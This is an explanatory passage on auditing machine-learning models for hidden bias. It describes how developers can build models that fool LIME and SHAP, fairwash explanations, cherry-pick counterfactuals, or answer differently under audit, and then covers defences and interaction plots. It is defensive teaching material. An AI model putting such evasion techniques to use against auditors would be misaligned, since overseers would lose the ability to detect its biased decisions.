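A developer can make LIME and SHAP hide a bias by building a model that treats the unrealistic records these explainers generate differently from real cases. The explanation then describes the model's behavior on the made-up records and leaves out its biased decisions about real people. Partial dependence plots have the same weakness. An auditor who can see the decisions about real people can find the bias without an explainer.

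### The 2020 demonstration

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated the weakness on three public datasets. The first covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with their scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The second, Communities and Crime, covers 1,994 American communities, and the third, German Credit, covers 1,000 loan applicants. For each dataset, the researchers wrote a model that used only one sensitive attribute to make decisions, which was race in the first two datasets and sex in the third. They then made versions intended to deceive LIME or SHAP, and explained these versions' decisions on the 10% of records they had held back.

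| Dataset | Sensitive attribute loses first place in LIME | Sensitive attribute loses first place in SHAP | Original decisions kept by the version aimed at SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% of cases | 84% of cases | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions aimed at LIME kept every original decision. The attack was less effective against SHAP. In a second version of the COMPAS experiment, it displaced race as the top input for only 67% of defendants. In an example from the same data, the bar for race in the SHAP chart became much shorter but did not disappear, while LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to exactly zero. An auditor who reads the whole SHAP chart, not just the top input, therefore has some chance of noticing the bias.

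These models were extreme. If a model labeled every Black defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, somebody would probably notice before long. The experiment doesn't measure how well a developer could hide a weaker bias in a model that also uses legitimate inputs, which is the more likely case in a hospital.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS part of the original study and got nearly identical results. They used the original data and most of the original code, so the replication confirms the published numbers but adds little about other models. In the original study, models built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, and models built to deceive SHAP deceived LIME only to varying degrees. An auditor should therefore run both, and has no reason to announce in advance which explainer the audit will use.

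### Fairwashing

A company can also mislead an auditor without altering an unfair model, by choosing to present an explanation that makes the model look fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) gave this practice its name.

They imagined a group of customers who complain of unfair treatment and ask how the model decides. The company answers with a short list of if-then rules that reproduces most of the model's decisions. The researchers tested this with a model trained on the census income data that Patel also used. It predicted a high income for men and for women at rates that differed by 13 percentage points. They found a rule list that agreed with 90.8% of the model's decisions but had a gap of only 5.8 points. On the Florida data, the model's gap was 17 points and the list's was 8, but the list agreed with only 74.8% of decisions, which ought to make an auditor suspicious.

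The list can agree with the model on 90.8% of predictions and still show a much smaller gap between men and women. Among 1,000 people, half of them women, the list would differ from the model on 92. Changing 36 predictions, all for one sex and in the same direction, would reduce the gap from 13 points to 5.8.

Explanations of single decisions are even easier to cherry-pick. Aïvodji and colleagues studied 2,634 women for whom the model had predicted a low income and whose close neighbours in the data showed a gap between the sexes. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction but had no gap among those neighbours. A fair-looking explanation of a single decision is therefore almost no evidence that the model is fair.

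An auditor can't count on a list tailored to one group of complainants failing on other people. Aïvodji and colleagues saw slightly lower agreement between the list and the model on new cases, but a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), found that such explanations carry over to new people and even to other models. It is better to look at where the list and the model disagree. If most disagreements are women for whom the list predicts a high income and the model a low one, the list is hiding how often the model predicts low incomes for women. The auditor needs the model's actual decisions for this, and those also allow a more direct check.

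### Counting decisions on real records

Suppose a hospital is about to use a model that selects patients for extra support after discharge. The vendor supplies SHAP charts in which race has a value near zero. The auditor draws 1,000 of last year's discharge records at random, from before the hospital offered the support, and runs the model on them unedited. The records include each patient's race and whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days. The numbers are invented:

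| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 500 | 500 |
| Selected by the model | 60 (12%) | 130 (26%) |
| Patients who returned to hospital | 100 | 100 |
| Selected among those who returned | 40 (40%) | 70 (70%) |
| Patients who did not return | 400 | 400 |
| Selected among those who did not return | 20 (5%) | 60 (15%) |

Black and White patients returned to hospital equally often, but the model selects White patients more than twice as often as Black patients. Among the patients who returned, and so probably needed the support, it misses 60% of Black patients and 30% of White patients. The model fails all three fairness tests from section 1, and these counts do not depend on the SHAP charts.

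The developer cannot easily evade this check, because a deceptive model has to treat real records in the biased way to do what the developer wants. If the developer adjusted it to select both groups evenly on records like these, the counts would show no bias, but the model would also treat patients with such records evenly.

Comparing how often Black defendants and other defendants are labeled high-risk would immediately expose the bias in Slack and colleagues' COMPAS models. About 51 in every 100 defendants in the dataset are Black, and the original model labels all 51 high-risk and none of the other 49. The version designed to fool SHAP changes about 9 of those 100 decisions. Even if those 9 changes narrowed the gap between the groups as much as possible, it would still be more than 80 percentage points.

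An auditor needs more records to find a weaker bias. In the hospital example, the difference of 30 points among patients who returned has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. With 100 records instead of 1,000, only ten patients in each group would have returned. The margin would then be about 42 points, so the auditor couldn't rule out chance.

Totals can also conceal a bias. If the model selected too few young Black patients and too many old ones, the errors could cancel out. The auditor should therefore repeat the count within age bands, which again requires more records.

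The counts don't show whether the gap comes from race itself, a proxy such as district, or a real difference in some other risk factor. They also depend on which outcome the auditor uses. Counting high costs instead of returns to hospital could repeat the mistake behind the care-management algorithm.

Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* that a company that picks the records for its own audit can submit a sample that looks both fair and representative, so the auditor must choose the records. Statistical tests can expose some of these samples, but only if someone with access to the full dataset compares the sample with it.

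A worse possibility is that the company's model gives different answers in the audit than in daily work. Lafargue and colleagues recall that Volkswagen engineered cars to detect an emissions test and run cleaner during it. A model that worked this way would pass the count on the auditor's 1,000 records and still give biased answers about patients in daily work.

The remedy is to compare the audit answers with another source of information about the model's decisions. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tested this on census data, with a second source that was itself unreliable. The chance of catching the company was 80%, 70% or 57%, depending on which of three methods it used to alter its answers. A hospital is probably in a better position, because it can save every score the model produces during normal use. The auditor can then submit the same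 records again and look for scores that have changed, or do the count on the saved scores.

In the simplest case, the auditor needs real records, each patient's group, the model's decisions and the later outcomes. The auditor does not need the code or access to the inside of the model. The most common obstacle is probably missing data on race, since without it nobody can fill in the table's columns.

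### Repairing the explanation

An auditor who has found a gap will still want to know which inputs are responsible, which is a reason to make explainers harder to deceive. Three defences take different approaches, and their developers tested each against models like those of Slack and colleagues.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes a method that looks for signs of deception in the model's decisions. The auditor collects realistic records and gets the model's decision on each. For every query the explainer sends, the method finds the most similar real records and checks whether the model gave them the same decision as the query. Some disagreement is normal, but the method raises an alarm if disagreement is much more common for the explainer's queries than for real records.

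Carmichael and Scheirer tested their detection method on the same three datasets, with and without deception. With the right threshold, it caught every deceptive model without a false alarm. For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, because one honest model scored 0.11 and two deceptive ones scored 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer knew which models were honest, so they could choose the threshold to fit, but an auditor whose new model scored 0.115 would not know what to conclude. Deception is harder to detect with LIME because its queries are less realistic, so even an honest model may produce odd outputs for them.

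The method can also repair an explanation by discarding the suspicious queries and generating replacements. On COMPAS, this brought race back to the top of the rankings. The auditor needs only the model's final decisions, and the method worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS data. But realistic records can be hard to collect, and each query may cost money. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model whose answers are disguised only occasionally, which would be harder to catch. They also point out that a company might disguise its model's answers for other reasons, such as protecting privacy or preventing competitors from copying the model, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the model is biased.

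Chauhan and colleagues built a simpler tool, SHLIME, which multiplies LIME's value for each input by SHAP's. They had noticed that LIME and SHAP fail under different conditions. In their tests, SHLIME still identified race in some conditions where one of the two alone had started to fail. It needs no more access than LIME and SHAP do.

Multiplying LIME and SHAP values is an odd way to combine them, though. If a model is built so that LIME gives race a value of zero, the product is zero however large the SHAP value is. Two negative values give a positive product, which loses the direction of the effect. The results also no longer add up to the prediction. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test SHLIME against a model designed to deceive it, and without that test there isn't much reason to rely on it. An auditor who looks at the LIME and SHAP charts side by side has the same information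 and can see when they disagree.

The third defence, AXE, checks finished explanations against real records and never runs the model on made-up ones (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*). Suppose one explanation of a defendant's score names race as the main input and another names age. AXE predicts the model's decision on this defendant from its decisions on the real defendants most similar in race alone, then does the same with age. If the model decides by race, the prediction from race will nearly always be right and the one from age will often be wrong, so AXE gives the explanation that names race a higher score.

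Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with two older measures on ten deceptive models. A measure failed if it did not score the correct explanation above the misleading ones. AXE never failed. The older measures, which track how the prediction changes when inputs are edited, failed three and seven times. On one COMPAS model, the correct explanation scored 0.99 on AXE and the misleading one 0.74. Since a misleading explanation can score that high, an auditor should compare several candidate explanations rather than trust one because it scores well.

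The test was easy because the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming a single important input, and the models again decided by one sensitive attribute. AXE would have trouble with the hospital model in the table above, which selects 12% of Black patients and 26% of White patients. Because most patients of either race are not selected, predicting the model's decision from patients of the same race would give "not selected" for everyone, which is right for 810 of the 1,000. Predicting it from an irrelevant input would usually give the same answer and the same score. AXE could therefore rate race as no more important than an irrelevant input, although the simple count shows a gap of 14 percentage points.

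To use AXE, an auditor needs real records that include the sensitive attribute, along with the model's decisions on them. The count requires little else, so it makes sense to do it first and then use AXE to judge competing explanations of a gap the auditor has already found.

### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations, which take the form of advice, allow another kind of deception. Each describes a change to a person's record that would have reversed the decision. There are usually many such changes, and whoever provides the explanation can choose which one to give.

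*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks why she was refused a loan. The lender replies that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said that it prefers explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have given the second one. The paper calls an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under the rule that the provider really uses to rank explanations, provided that the rule is sound and was fixed beforehand.

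The researchers asked how often an auditor would notice the manipulation at three levels of access. With the most access, the auditor has the model, the code that searches for explanations, the random settings and the stated ranking rule. In one experiment on census data, the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor reran the search for ten people and found nothing wrong, but eight of the first 100 people had received an explanation that was worse than the best available one.

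So even an auditor with full access can easily miss the deception. If 8% of cases reveal it, an auditor who checks ten at random has about a 43% chance of seeing none of them. With 50 cases, the chance is under 2%. Detection also depends on the rule the provider claims to use for choosing explanations. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's actual record, ten people were enough to expose the deception, because this rule produces fewer ties. A provider could look at all the explanations before announcing a rule, then pick a reasonable-sounding one that favours the explanations it wants to give.

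At the middle level, the auditor lacks some information, such as the random settings, and detection is much harder because chance alone changes the explanations a great deal. Hinns and colleagues made 100 matched comparisons between searches that avoided the sensitive inputs and searches that didn't. In 25 of them, the searches that avoided those inputs found explanations with fewer changes on average, so their explanations looked better than the honest ones.

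An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting cherry-picking. Customers who pooled their letters from the lender would be in this position. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if the auditor knows nothing about the model, the search method or the ranking rule, since any explanation could then be the best one. They recommend that auditors rely less on detection and require a standard, reproducible procedure. This helps only if the provider commits to the procedure before seeing its results.

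An auditor who can query the model can avoid most of this difficulty with the switching test from section 2. In the loan example, switching the applicant's sex reverses the decision, whichever explanation the lender chose. But the edited record is made up, so a model built to deceive explainers might return a misleading decision for it. The auditor can avoid this by comparing real applicants of both sexes with similar incomes and work histories, if there are enough of them.

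### Claims that deception is impossible to prevent

Some researchers have drawn a much more general conclusion from the demonstrations. Popoola and Sheppard's 2026 survey of more than 300 publications says in its introduction that earlier work proved that no explainer of a very broad kind can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. A later passage adds that the problem can't be fixed for any post-hoc explainer.

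*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem about explanations that measure how a model's output responds to tiny changes in each input. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or SHAP. It assumes that real data vary in far fewer independent ways than there are inputs, as photographs do. Under that assumption, for any model there is another that gives the same output on all real data but has explanations close to whatever the developer chooses.

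The theorem limits the error to the number of ways the data vary divided by the number of inputs, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. For images with 10,000 pixels that vary in 100 ways, the limit is 0.01, so the developer has almost complete control over the explanation. For a hospital table with 20 inputs that vary in 15 ways, the limit is 0.75. A developer might still succeed with such a table, but the theorem guarantees very little.

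Anders and colleagues also propose a repair, which keeps only the part of an explanation that concerns changes found among real data. In a small credit example, the original model relied mainly on the applicant's sex. The deceptive version made the same decisions, but its explanations pointed to income and tax. After the repair, the explanations of both versions highlighted the same inputs. The repair also made deception considerably harder in tests on images, although preparing it for one set of small colour photographs took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

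The survey correctly says in another passage that Anders and colleagues constructed particular attacks and did not prove a universal impossibility theorem. Two of its other summaries are also wrong. It credits Aïvodji and colleagues with a theoretical analysis of which models a company can fairwash, but their 2019 paper presents a search method and experiments. It describes the work of Lafargue and colleagues as an attack on LIME, but that work is about who chooses the records for an audit.

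Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc explainers can't certify fairness (section 2) because, for any explainer that can only query a model, there are a fair model and an unfair one with the same explanations. They only sketch a proof, which imagines a model that is unfair to real people but matches a fair model on every record the auditor queries. This works only if the auditor never submits a real record on which the two models differ. An auditor who runs the model on 1,000 real discharge records would very likely submit many such records.

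A second problem is that the sketch doesn't produce the pair of models that the result requires. The survey defines a model as fair if people who are alike in every relevant respect receive the same range of explanations, whatever their group. Two models with identical explanations for every person are therefore either both fair or both unfair by this definition.

The experiments of Slack and colleagues show that a biased model can produce a LIME or SHAP chart with no sign of bias, so such a chart can't rule out bias. The count can't fully rule it out either, since 1,000 records may include only a handful of patients from a small group, but the auditor can reduce that uncertainty by collecting more records.

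## How does a partial dependence plot show that the effect of heart rate depends on age?

A partial dependence plot can show two inputs at once, with a separate heart-rate curve for each age. If the curves are parallel, a fast heart rate adds the same amount to the average prediction at every age. If they spread apart, the amount depends on age, which is called an interaction between the two inputs.

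In the table from section 1, a high heart rate adds 2 percentage points to a young patient's predicted risk and 14 to an old patient's. It is equally true that old age adds 4 points at a normal heart rate and 16 at a high one. Without an interaction, the model would be a sum of two separate parts,

$$f(x)=g(\text{heart rate})+k(\text{everything else})$$

and a high heart rate would add the same amount for everyone.

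An auditor has a particular reason to look for interactions with a sensitive attribute, because a model can treat a group worse only in some situations. If the 20% in the table is too high, for example, the model may still be right about all other old patients. A chart with a single bar for age does not show where the error is.

### What a simpler model misses

The usual simple model for a yes-or-no outcome in medicine is logistic regression. It works with odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk, so a risk of 20% is odds of 0.25. Each risk factor adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds:

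$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1\,\text{old}+b_2\,\text{high}$$

Here "old" and "high" are 1 if the description fits the patient and 0 otherwise. Adding to the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds, so a high heart rate multiplies the odds by the same factor at every age. This factor can depend on age only if an analyst thinks to add an interaction term, $b_3\times\text{old}\times\text{high}$.

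Suppose a regression without that term matches the first three cells of the table. A high heart rate raises a young patient's risk from 2% to 4%, which multiplies the odds by 2.04. Old age raises the risk of a patient with a normal heart rate from 2% to 6%, which multiplies the odds by 3.13. For an old patient with a high heart rate, the regression multiplies the starting odds of 0.0204 by both factors. The result is odds of 0.130, or a risk of 11.5%, whereas the complex model predicts 20%.

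Standard regression fitting, though, finds the best compromise across all the patients, so it would not usually match three cells and ignore the fourth. With equal numbers of the four kinds of patient, and outcomes at exactly the rates in the table, the fitted risks would be 1.4%, 4.6%, 6.6% and 19.4%. Each is within 0.6 percentage points of the rate in the table, although the regression now exaggerates the effect of a high heart rate in young patients.

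The regression does much worse when the patients who show the interaction are rare. If there is one old patient with a high heart rate for every ten patients of each other kind, the fitted risk for that patient is 16.1%, and it approaches 11.5% as such patients become rarer. The regression is therefore least accurate for small groups, but its overall accuracy barely drops because those groups contain few patients.

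Models built from decision trees can find an interaction without a special term for it. A tree can split the patients by age and then split only the older ones by heart rate. Trees can also fit chance patterns this way, so an interaction in the model may not exist in patients.

### Drawing and reading the plot

To draw a two-way PDP for age and heart rate, the analyst goes through these steps:

1. Choose some ages and some heart rates, for example three ages and four heart rates.
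2. Take one pair, such as age 80 and 120 beats per minute, and write both values into every patient's record.
3. Run the model on all the edited records and average the predictions.
4. Repeat this for every other pair.
5. Plot the averages, either as a coloured grid or as one heart-rate curve for each age.

With 1,000 patients and 12 pairs, this takes 12,000 predictions. The formula is the one from section 1 with two inputs fixed instead of one:

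$$\hat f(a,h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f\bigl(a,h,x_{\text{rest}}^{(i)}\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the chosen age, $h$ is the chosen heart rate and $x_{\text{rest}}^{(i)}$ is the rest of patient $i$'s record. The result for a larger hospital model might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Age | 60 beats per minute | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 60 | 4% | 4% | 6% | 9% |
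| 80 | 6% | 7% | 12% | 20% |

The plot shows an interaction because the gap between the curves for ages 40 and 80 changes with heart rate. The gap grows from 4 points at 60 beats per minute to 5, 9 and then 16 as heart rate rises, with most of the growth above 80. If the model only added a fixed amount for age, the curve for age 80 would still be above the curve for age 40 at every heart rate, but the gap would stay the same. Going from 60 to 120 beats per minute adds 2 points at age 40, 5 at age 60 and 14 at age 80.

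The curves for different ages can bend and still be parallel. If risk rose steeply above 100 beats per minute, but by the same number of points at every age, heart rate and age would not interact. Converging curves would mean that heart rate matters less in older patients, and crossing curves would mean that the same heart rate raises risk at one age and lowers it at another.

For the four-cell model, the two-way PDP is the table itself, because there are no other inputs to average over. The one-way PDP for heart rate is the average of the table's two rows. In a larger model, the two-way plot averages over every input except age and heart rate. If the interaction existed only in patients who take no heart drugs, the plot would make it look weaker than it is in those patients.

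### Putting a number on it

A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs, and few people would look carefully at 190 plots. Friedman and a colleague, Bogdan Popescu, proposed the H-statistic, which measures how much of the joint effect of two inputs is not the sum of their separate effects. Its square is

$$H^2=\frac{\sum_i\bigl[\hat f_{ah}(a_i,h_i)-\hat f_a(a_i)-\hat f_h(h_i)\bigr]^2}{\sum_i \hat f_{ah}(a_i,h_i)^2}$$

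where $\hat f_{ah}$ is the two-way partial dependence, $\hat f_a$ and $\hat f_h$ are the one-way versions, and the sums run over the patients. The analyst first subtracts the average from each of the three functions, so that each averages zero.

In the four-cell example, the overall average is 8%. The one-way PDP for age is 3% for young and 13% for old, so age contributes −5 or +5 percentage points. The PDP for heart rate is 4% or 12%, so heart rate contributes −4 or +4 points.

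| Patient | Prediction minus average | Age part | Heart-rate part | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, normal | −6 | −5 | −4 | +3 |
| Young, high | −4 | −5 | +4 | −3 |
| Old, normal | −2 | +5 | −4 | −3 |
| Old, high | +12 | +5 | +4 | +3 |

Added together, the separate parts are off by 3 points in every cell. The squares of the last column add up to 36, and the squares of the first column of numbers add up to 200, so H² is 36/200, or 0.18, and H is about 0.42. Some software reports H and some reports H², so it is worth checking which. The straight line that LIME fitted in section 1 accounted for 82% of the variation between the cells, and this interaction accounts for the other 18%.

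Because H is a ratio, it is a poor guide to whether an interaction matters. Suppose a model predicts 8% for three kinds of patient and 8.4% for the fourth. H is then 0.58, higher than in the running example, although no clinician would care about the difference. H also doesn't show the direction of the effect. No natural cut-off separates real interactions from spurious ones, since chance wiggles in a flexible model also push H above zero. H is probably most useful for ranking pairs of features, so that the analyst knows which to plot first.

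### Percentage points or odds

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. If the fourth cell were 11.5%, the logistic regression would fit the table perfectly, with no interaction in log-odds. There would still be an interaction in risk, because adding the separate effects to the starting 2% gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8%, which is 3.5 points below 11.5%.

The next table keeps the first three cells fixed and varies the fourth. For young patients, a high heart rate always adds 2 points and multiplies the odds by 2.04.

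| Risk for an old patient with a high heart rate | Points added by a high heart rate in old patients | Factor by which it multiplies their odds |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 | 1.36 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.74 |
| 11.5% | 5.5 | 2.04 |
| 20% | 14 | 3.92 |

At 10%, a high heart rate adds twice as many percentage points in old patients as in young ones, but it multiplies their odds by less, so which group shows the larger effect depends on the scale. At 20%, as in the running example, the effect is larger in old patients on both scales. The choice of scale still changes the size of the interaction, with H² falling from 0.18 to 0.03 when it is calculated in log-odds.

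A hospital deciding who gets extra nursing should probably look at risk, because percentage points convert directly into numbers of patients. Fourteen extra points means 14 more predicted deteriorations among 100 patients. An analyst who wants to know whether the model has learned something a logistic regression could not should look at log-odds. Even a plain logistic regression gives diverging curves on a plot of risk, so diverging curves there do not by themselves show that the complex model has learned anything more.

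### One curve per patient

The two-way PDP requires the analyst to name both inputs. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2014), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues proposed a plot that needs only one. It contains an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for each patient, showing what the model would predict for that patient at every heart rate if the rest of the record stayed the same. The ordinary PDP is the average of these curves.

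In the four-cell example, every young patient's curve rises from 2% to 4% and every old patient's curve rises from 6% to 20%. The PDP runs between these two groups of curves. If the model had no interactions involving heart rate, all the curves would have the same shape and differ only in height.

With hundreds of patients, the curves start at many different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues suggest shifting every curve to start at zero. The young patients' curves then go from 0 to 2 points and the old patients' from 0 to 14. Goldstein and colleagues also suggest plotting the slope of each curve. The slopes are identical when there is no interaction, and their spread shows at which heart rates the effect begins to differ between patients.

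Goldstein and colleagues tried this on a model of house prices in Boston, where the input was the average age of the homes in a neighbourhood. The PDP was nearly flat, but the shifted curves spread up and down by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Their slopes were close to zero up to an age of about 60, after which some curves rose and others fell. To find out why, they coloured the curves by the number of rooms. Predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had more rooms than the median, and to fall where they had fewer.

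They also checked that the method does not show interactions that aren't there. They simulated data in which two inputs had only separate effects, and fitted a model that could include a joint effect. The curves came out parallel, which correctly showed that the model had included almost no joint effect. A one-way PDP could not have shown this, because an average curve looks the same whether or not the individual curves are parallel.

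ICE curves can reveal that some feature interacts with heart rate without identifying which one. Colouring the curves by a feature tests one candidate at a time. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) describes an earlier tool, REPID, that automates the search. REPID uses a decision tree to divide the patients into groups whose curves have similar shapes. In the running example, the tree would split the patients by age into two groups, with no variation left within either group.

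### What SHAP adds

A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per patient, with heart rate on the horizontal axis and the SHAP attribution for heart rate on the vertical axis. Without interactions, patients with the same heart rate would all get the same attribution, so if the dots at one heart rate spread out vertically, other inputs must be changing the effect of heart rate.

In the four-cell example, a high heart rate has an attribution of 5.5 points for an old patient, as calculated in section 1. The same calculation gives 2.5 for a young patient. For a normal heart rate, the attributions are −5.5 and −2.5. The spread between old and young patients correctly shows an interaction, but the plot understates it. Going from a normal to a high heart rate raises the attribution by 11 points in old patients and by 5 in young ones, while the predictions rise by 14 and 2. SHAP gives half of the joint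 effect to age, so that half is missing from the heart-rate plot.

Lundberg and colleagues recover it by computing SHAP interaction values, which divide each prediction among pairs of inputs as well as single ones. For inputs $i$ and $j$ the value is

$$\Phi_{i,j}=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-2)!}{2\,(|F|-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

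with the same symbols as in section 1. The bracket measures how much more the prediction changes when both inputs become known than the separate changes would suggest. With only two inputs, $S$ is empty and the fraction is one half. For an old patient with a high heart rate the bracket is 20 − 13 − 12 + 8 = 3 points, so the formula gives 1.5 to age with heart rate and another 1.5 to heart rate with age. Taking these out leaves 5 points for age alone and 4 for heart rate alone:

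$$8+5+4+1.5+1.5=20$$

For a young patient with a high heart rate, the bracketed term is −3 points. The bracketed terms match the leftovers in the H-statistic table because this example has only two inputs and all four combinations are equally common. H gives one number for the whole model, while the SHAP values show which patients the interaction affects and in which direction.

Interaction values used to take too long to calculate. For one dataset of kidney patients, Lundberg and colleagues estimate that getting accurate interaction values by sampling would have taken more than three years of processor time, compared with almost two days for ordinary SHAP values. Their exact method for tree models avoids sampling. It calculates the SHAP values for one input twice, first with the other input known and then with it unknown, and compares the results.

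One study applied SHAP to a model of mortality in 14,407 Americans who took part in a health survey in the early 1970s, 4,785 of whom had died by 1992. For the many participants with a systolic blood pressure of 180, that reading added between 0.2 and 0.6 to the logarithm of the hazard, which is the rate of dying at a given moment. This multiplies the rate by 1.2 to 1.8. Colouring each participant's dot on the plot by age showed that age explained most of the spread, and the interaction values confirmed it. High blood pressure raised the prediction more in younger people than in older ones.

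The scale may explain part of this. Suppose a younger person's yearly risk of death is 0.5% and an older person's is 5%. Multiplying the first by 1.8 adds 0.4 percentage points, and multiplying the second by 1.2 adds 1 point. High blood pressure would then have a larger absolute effect in the old, even though its relative effect is larger in the young. Both effects are medically plausible, but a reader who saw only the SHAP plot might conclude that high blood pressure hardly matters in old age.

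The same model predicted higher mortality for men than for women throughout life, with the biggest difference at age 60. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that deaths from heart disease among men around that age could explain the peak. They tested the whole model's accuracy on people it had not been trained on. That is reassuring about the model in general but doesn't test either interaction, since a model can predict well overall and still have one pattern wrong.

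### Using only real records

PDPs, ICE curves and the usual version of SHAP all run the model on edited records, some of which may be unrealistic. FINCH, a tool by Kleinau and colleagues, uses only real records. To explain the prediction for an 80-year-old, it would first plot the average prediction at each heart rate for all patients, then redraw the curve using only the patients closest in age to 80. The difference between the two curves shows what changes when age is taken into account. The analyst can then add a third input, such as a diagnosis, to see what changes next. Each group contains at least the 50 most similar patients, so it may include some who are not very similar, and the tool shows their spread as a warning.

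With averages of this kind, a curve that gets steeper in old patients might only reflect a difference in who has infections, even if the model adds a fixed amount for each risk factor. Friedman rejected such averages because of this drawback.

Because this method uses real patients, the analyst can redraw the curves using what happened to them instead of the model's predictions. If the predicted curves for young and old patients spread apart and the observed ones don't, the model has probably learned an interaction that doesn't exist. Plots made from edited records don't allow this comparison, since nobody knows what would have happened to a made-up patient.

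### Heart rate and age in real patients

The closest real counterpart to the running example is *Personalized predictions of patient outcomes during and after hospitalization using artificial intelligence* (Hilton, Milinovich and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group. The researchers trained gradient boosted trees on records of 1,485,880 hospital stays to predict outcomes including readmission within 30 days. Using SHAP to look for interactions, they found that a higher heart rate at discharge went with a higher predicted risk in older patients, and that this trend was weaker in younger patients.

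The effect was small even in the older patients, with SHAP values ranging from about −0.1 to between 0.1 and 0.2. If these values are in log-odds, as is usual for such models, they would lower a patient's risk from the model's baseline of 10% to about 9% or raise it to about 12%. Heart rate was not among the ten most important inputs, and adding inputs beyond those ten did not improve the predictions for the patients as a whole.

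The pattern has ordinary explanations. The data included children, whose hearts normally beat faster, so a rate of 130 is less unusual in a child than in an 80-year-old. Hilton and colleagues also point out that doctors are unlikely to discharge an adult with a very fast heart rate, so there are few such patients to learn from. The interaction may therefore reflect differences between children and adults more than differences between middle-aged and old people. It makes physiological sense, but it comes from a single health system, and Hilton and colleagues did not test it on data from elsewhere. They describe the work as hypothesis-generating.

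Research on cardiac arrests in hospital wards suggests a different pattern from the one in the invented table. Churpek, Yuen and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Vital Signs Between Elderly and Nonelderly Patients*, studied 269,956 admissions to five American hospitals, including 422 cardiac arrests. In the four hours before an arrest, the average heart rate was 88 in patients aged 65 or over and 99 in younger patients. Every vital sign predicted arrests better in the younger group.

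They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who had the outcome scored higher than one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Modified Early Warning Score, which combines several vital signs, had an AUC of 0.85 in younger patients and 0.71 in older ones. The invented table shows the opposite pattern, with heart rate alone having an AUC of 0.59 in young patients and 0.65 in old ones.

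This doesn't rule out an interaction like the one in the table. Churpek and colleagues studied cardiac arrest, which is much rarer than deterioration in general, and the AUC doesn't measure differences in percentage points. Older patients had arrests more than twice as often, at 2.2 per 1,000 admissions against 1.0. If those were the risks at a normal heart rate, and a high heart rate tripled the risk in young patients but only doubled it in old ones, it would still add slightly more arrests among the old, 2.2 per 1,000 admissions against 2.0. But given the finding, nobody should take the direction of the invented interaction as established.

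Physiology doesn't settle the direction either. Relias Media's *Don't make dangerous mistakes with elder vital sign assessment*, a trade newsletter article, warns that beta blockers and other heart drugs can prevent the fast heart rate that normally accompanies shock. In *Significance of body temperature in elderly patients with sepsis*, patients aged 75 or over had lower heart rates on the first day than younger patients but were more likely to die within 90 days. If many seriously ill old patients have a normal heart rate, a normal rate is less reassuring in old age, which would narrow the gap between the two cells. But an old patient whose heart races despite such drugs may be especially ill, which would widen the gap.

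*Multicenter Comparison of Machine Learning Methods and Conventional Regression* (2016) compared several models for predicting cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death among 269,999 ward patients. It trained them on the earliest 60% of the data and tested them on the remaining 40%. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.80. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77 when it could fit curves to the inputs and 0.74 when it could fit only straight lines.

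Letting the regression fit curves removed half of its shortfall, so that half did not come from a missing interaction. The other half may come from interactions, but these figures do not show which ones, or whether they include age and heart rate.

Wallisch, Agibetov and colleagues (2021), in *The roles of predictors in cardiovascular risk models*, came closer to the right kind of plot, although their models did not include heart rate. Three analysts used data on 1.5 million people from an Austrian health-screening programme to predict heart disease and strokes within a year, each with their favourite type of model. They drew PDPs for the regressions, neural networks and boosted trees together, with separate curves for women aged 40, 50, 60 and 70. These plots show whether the effect of cholesterol, for example, changes with age, and whether the models agree.

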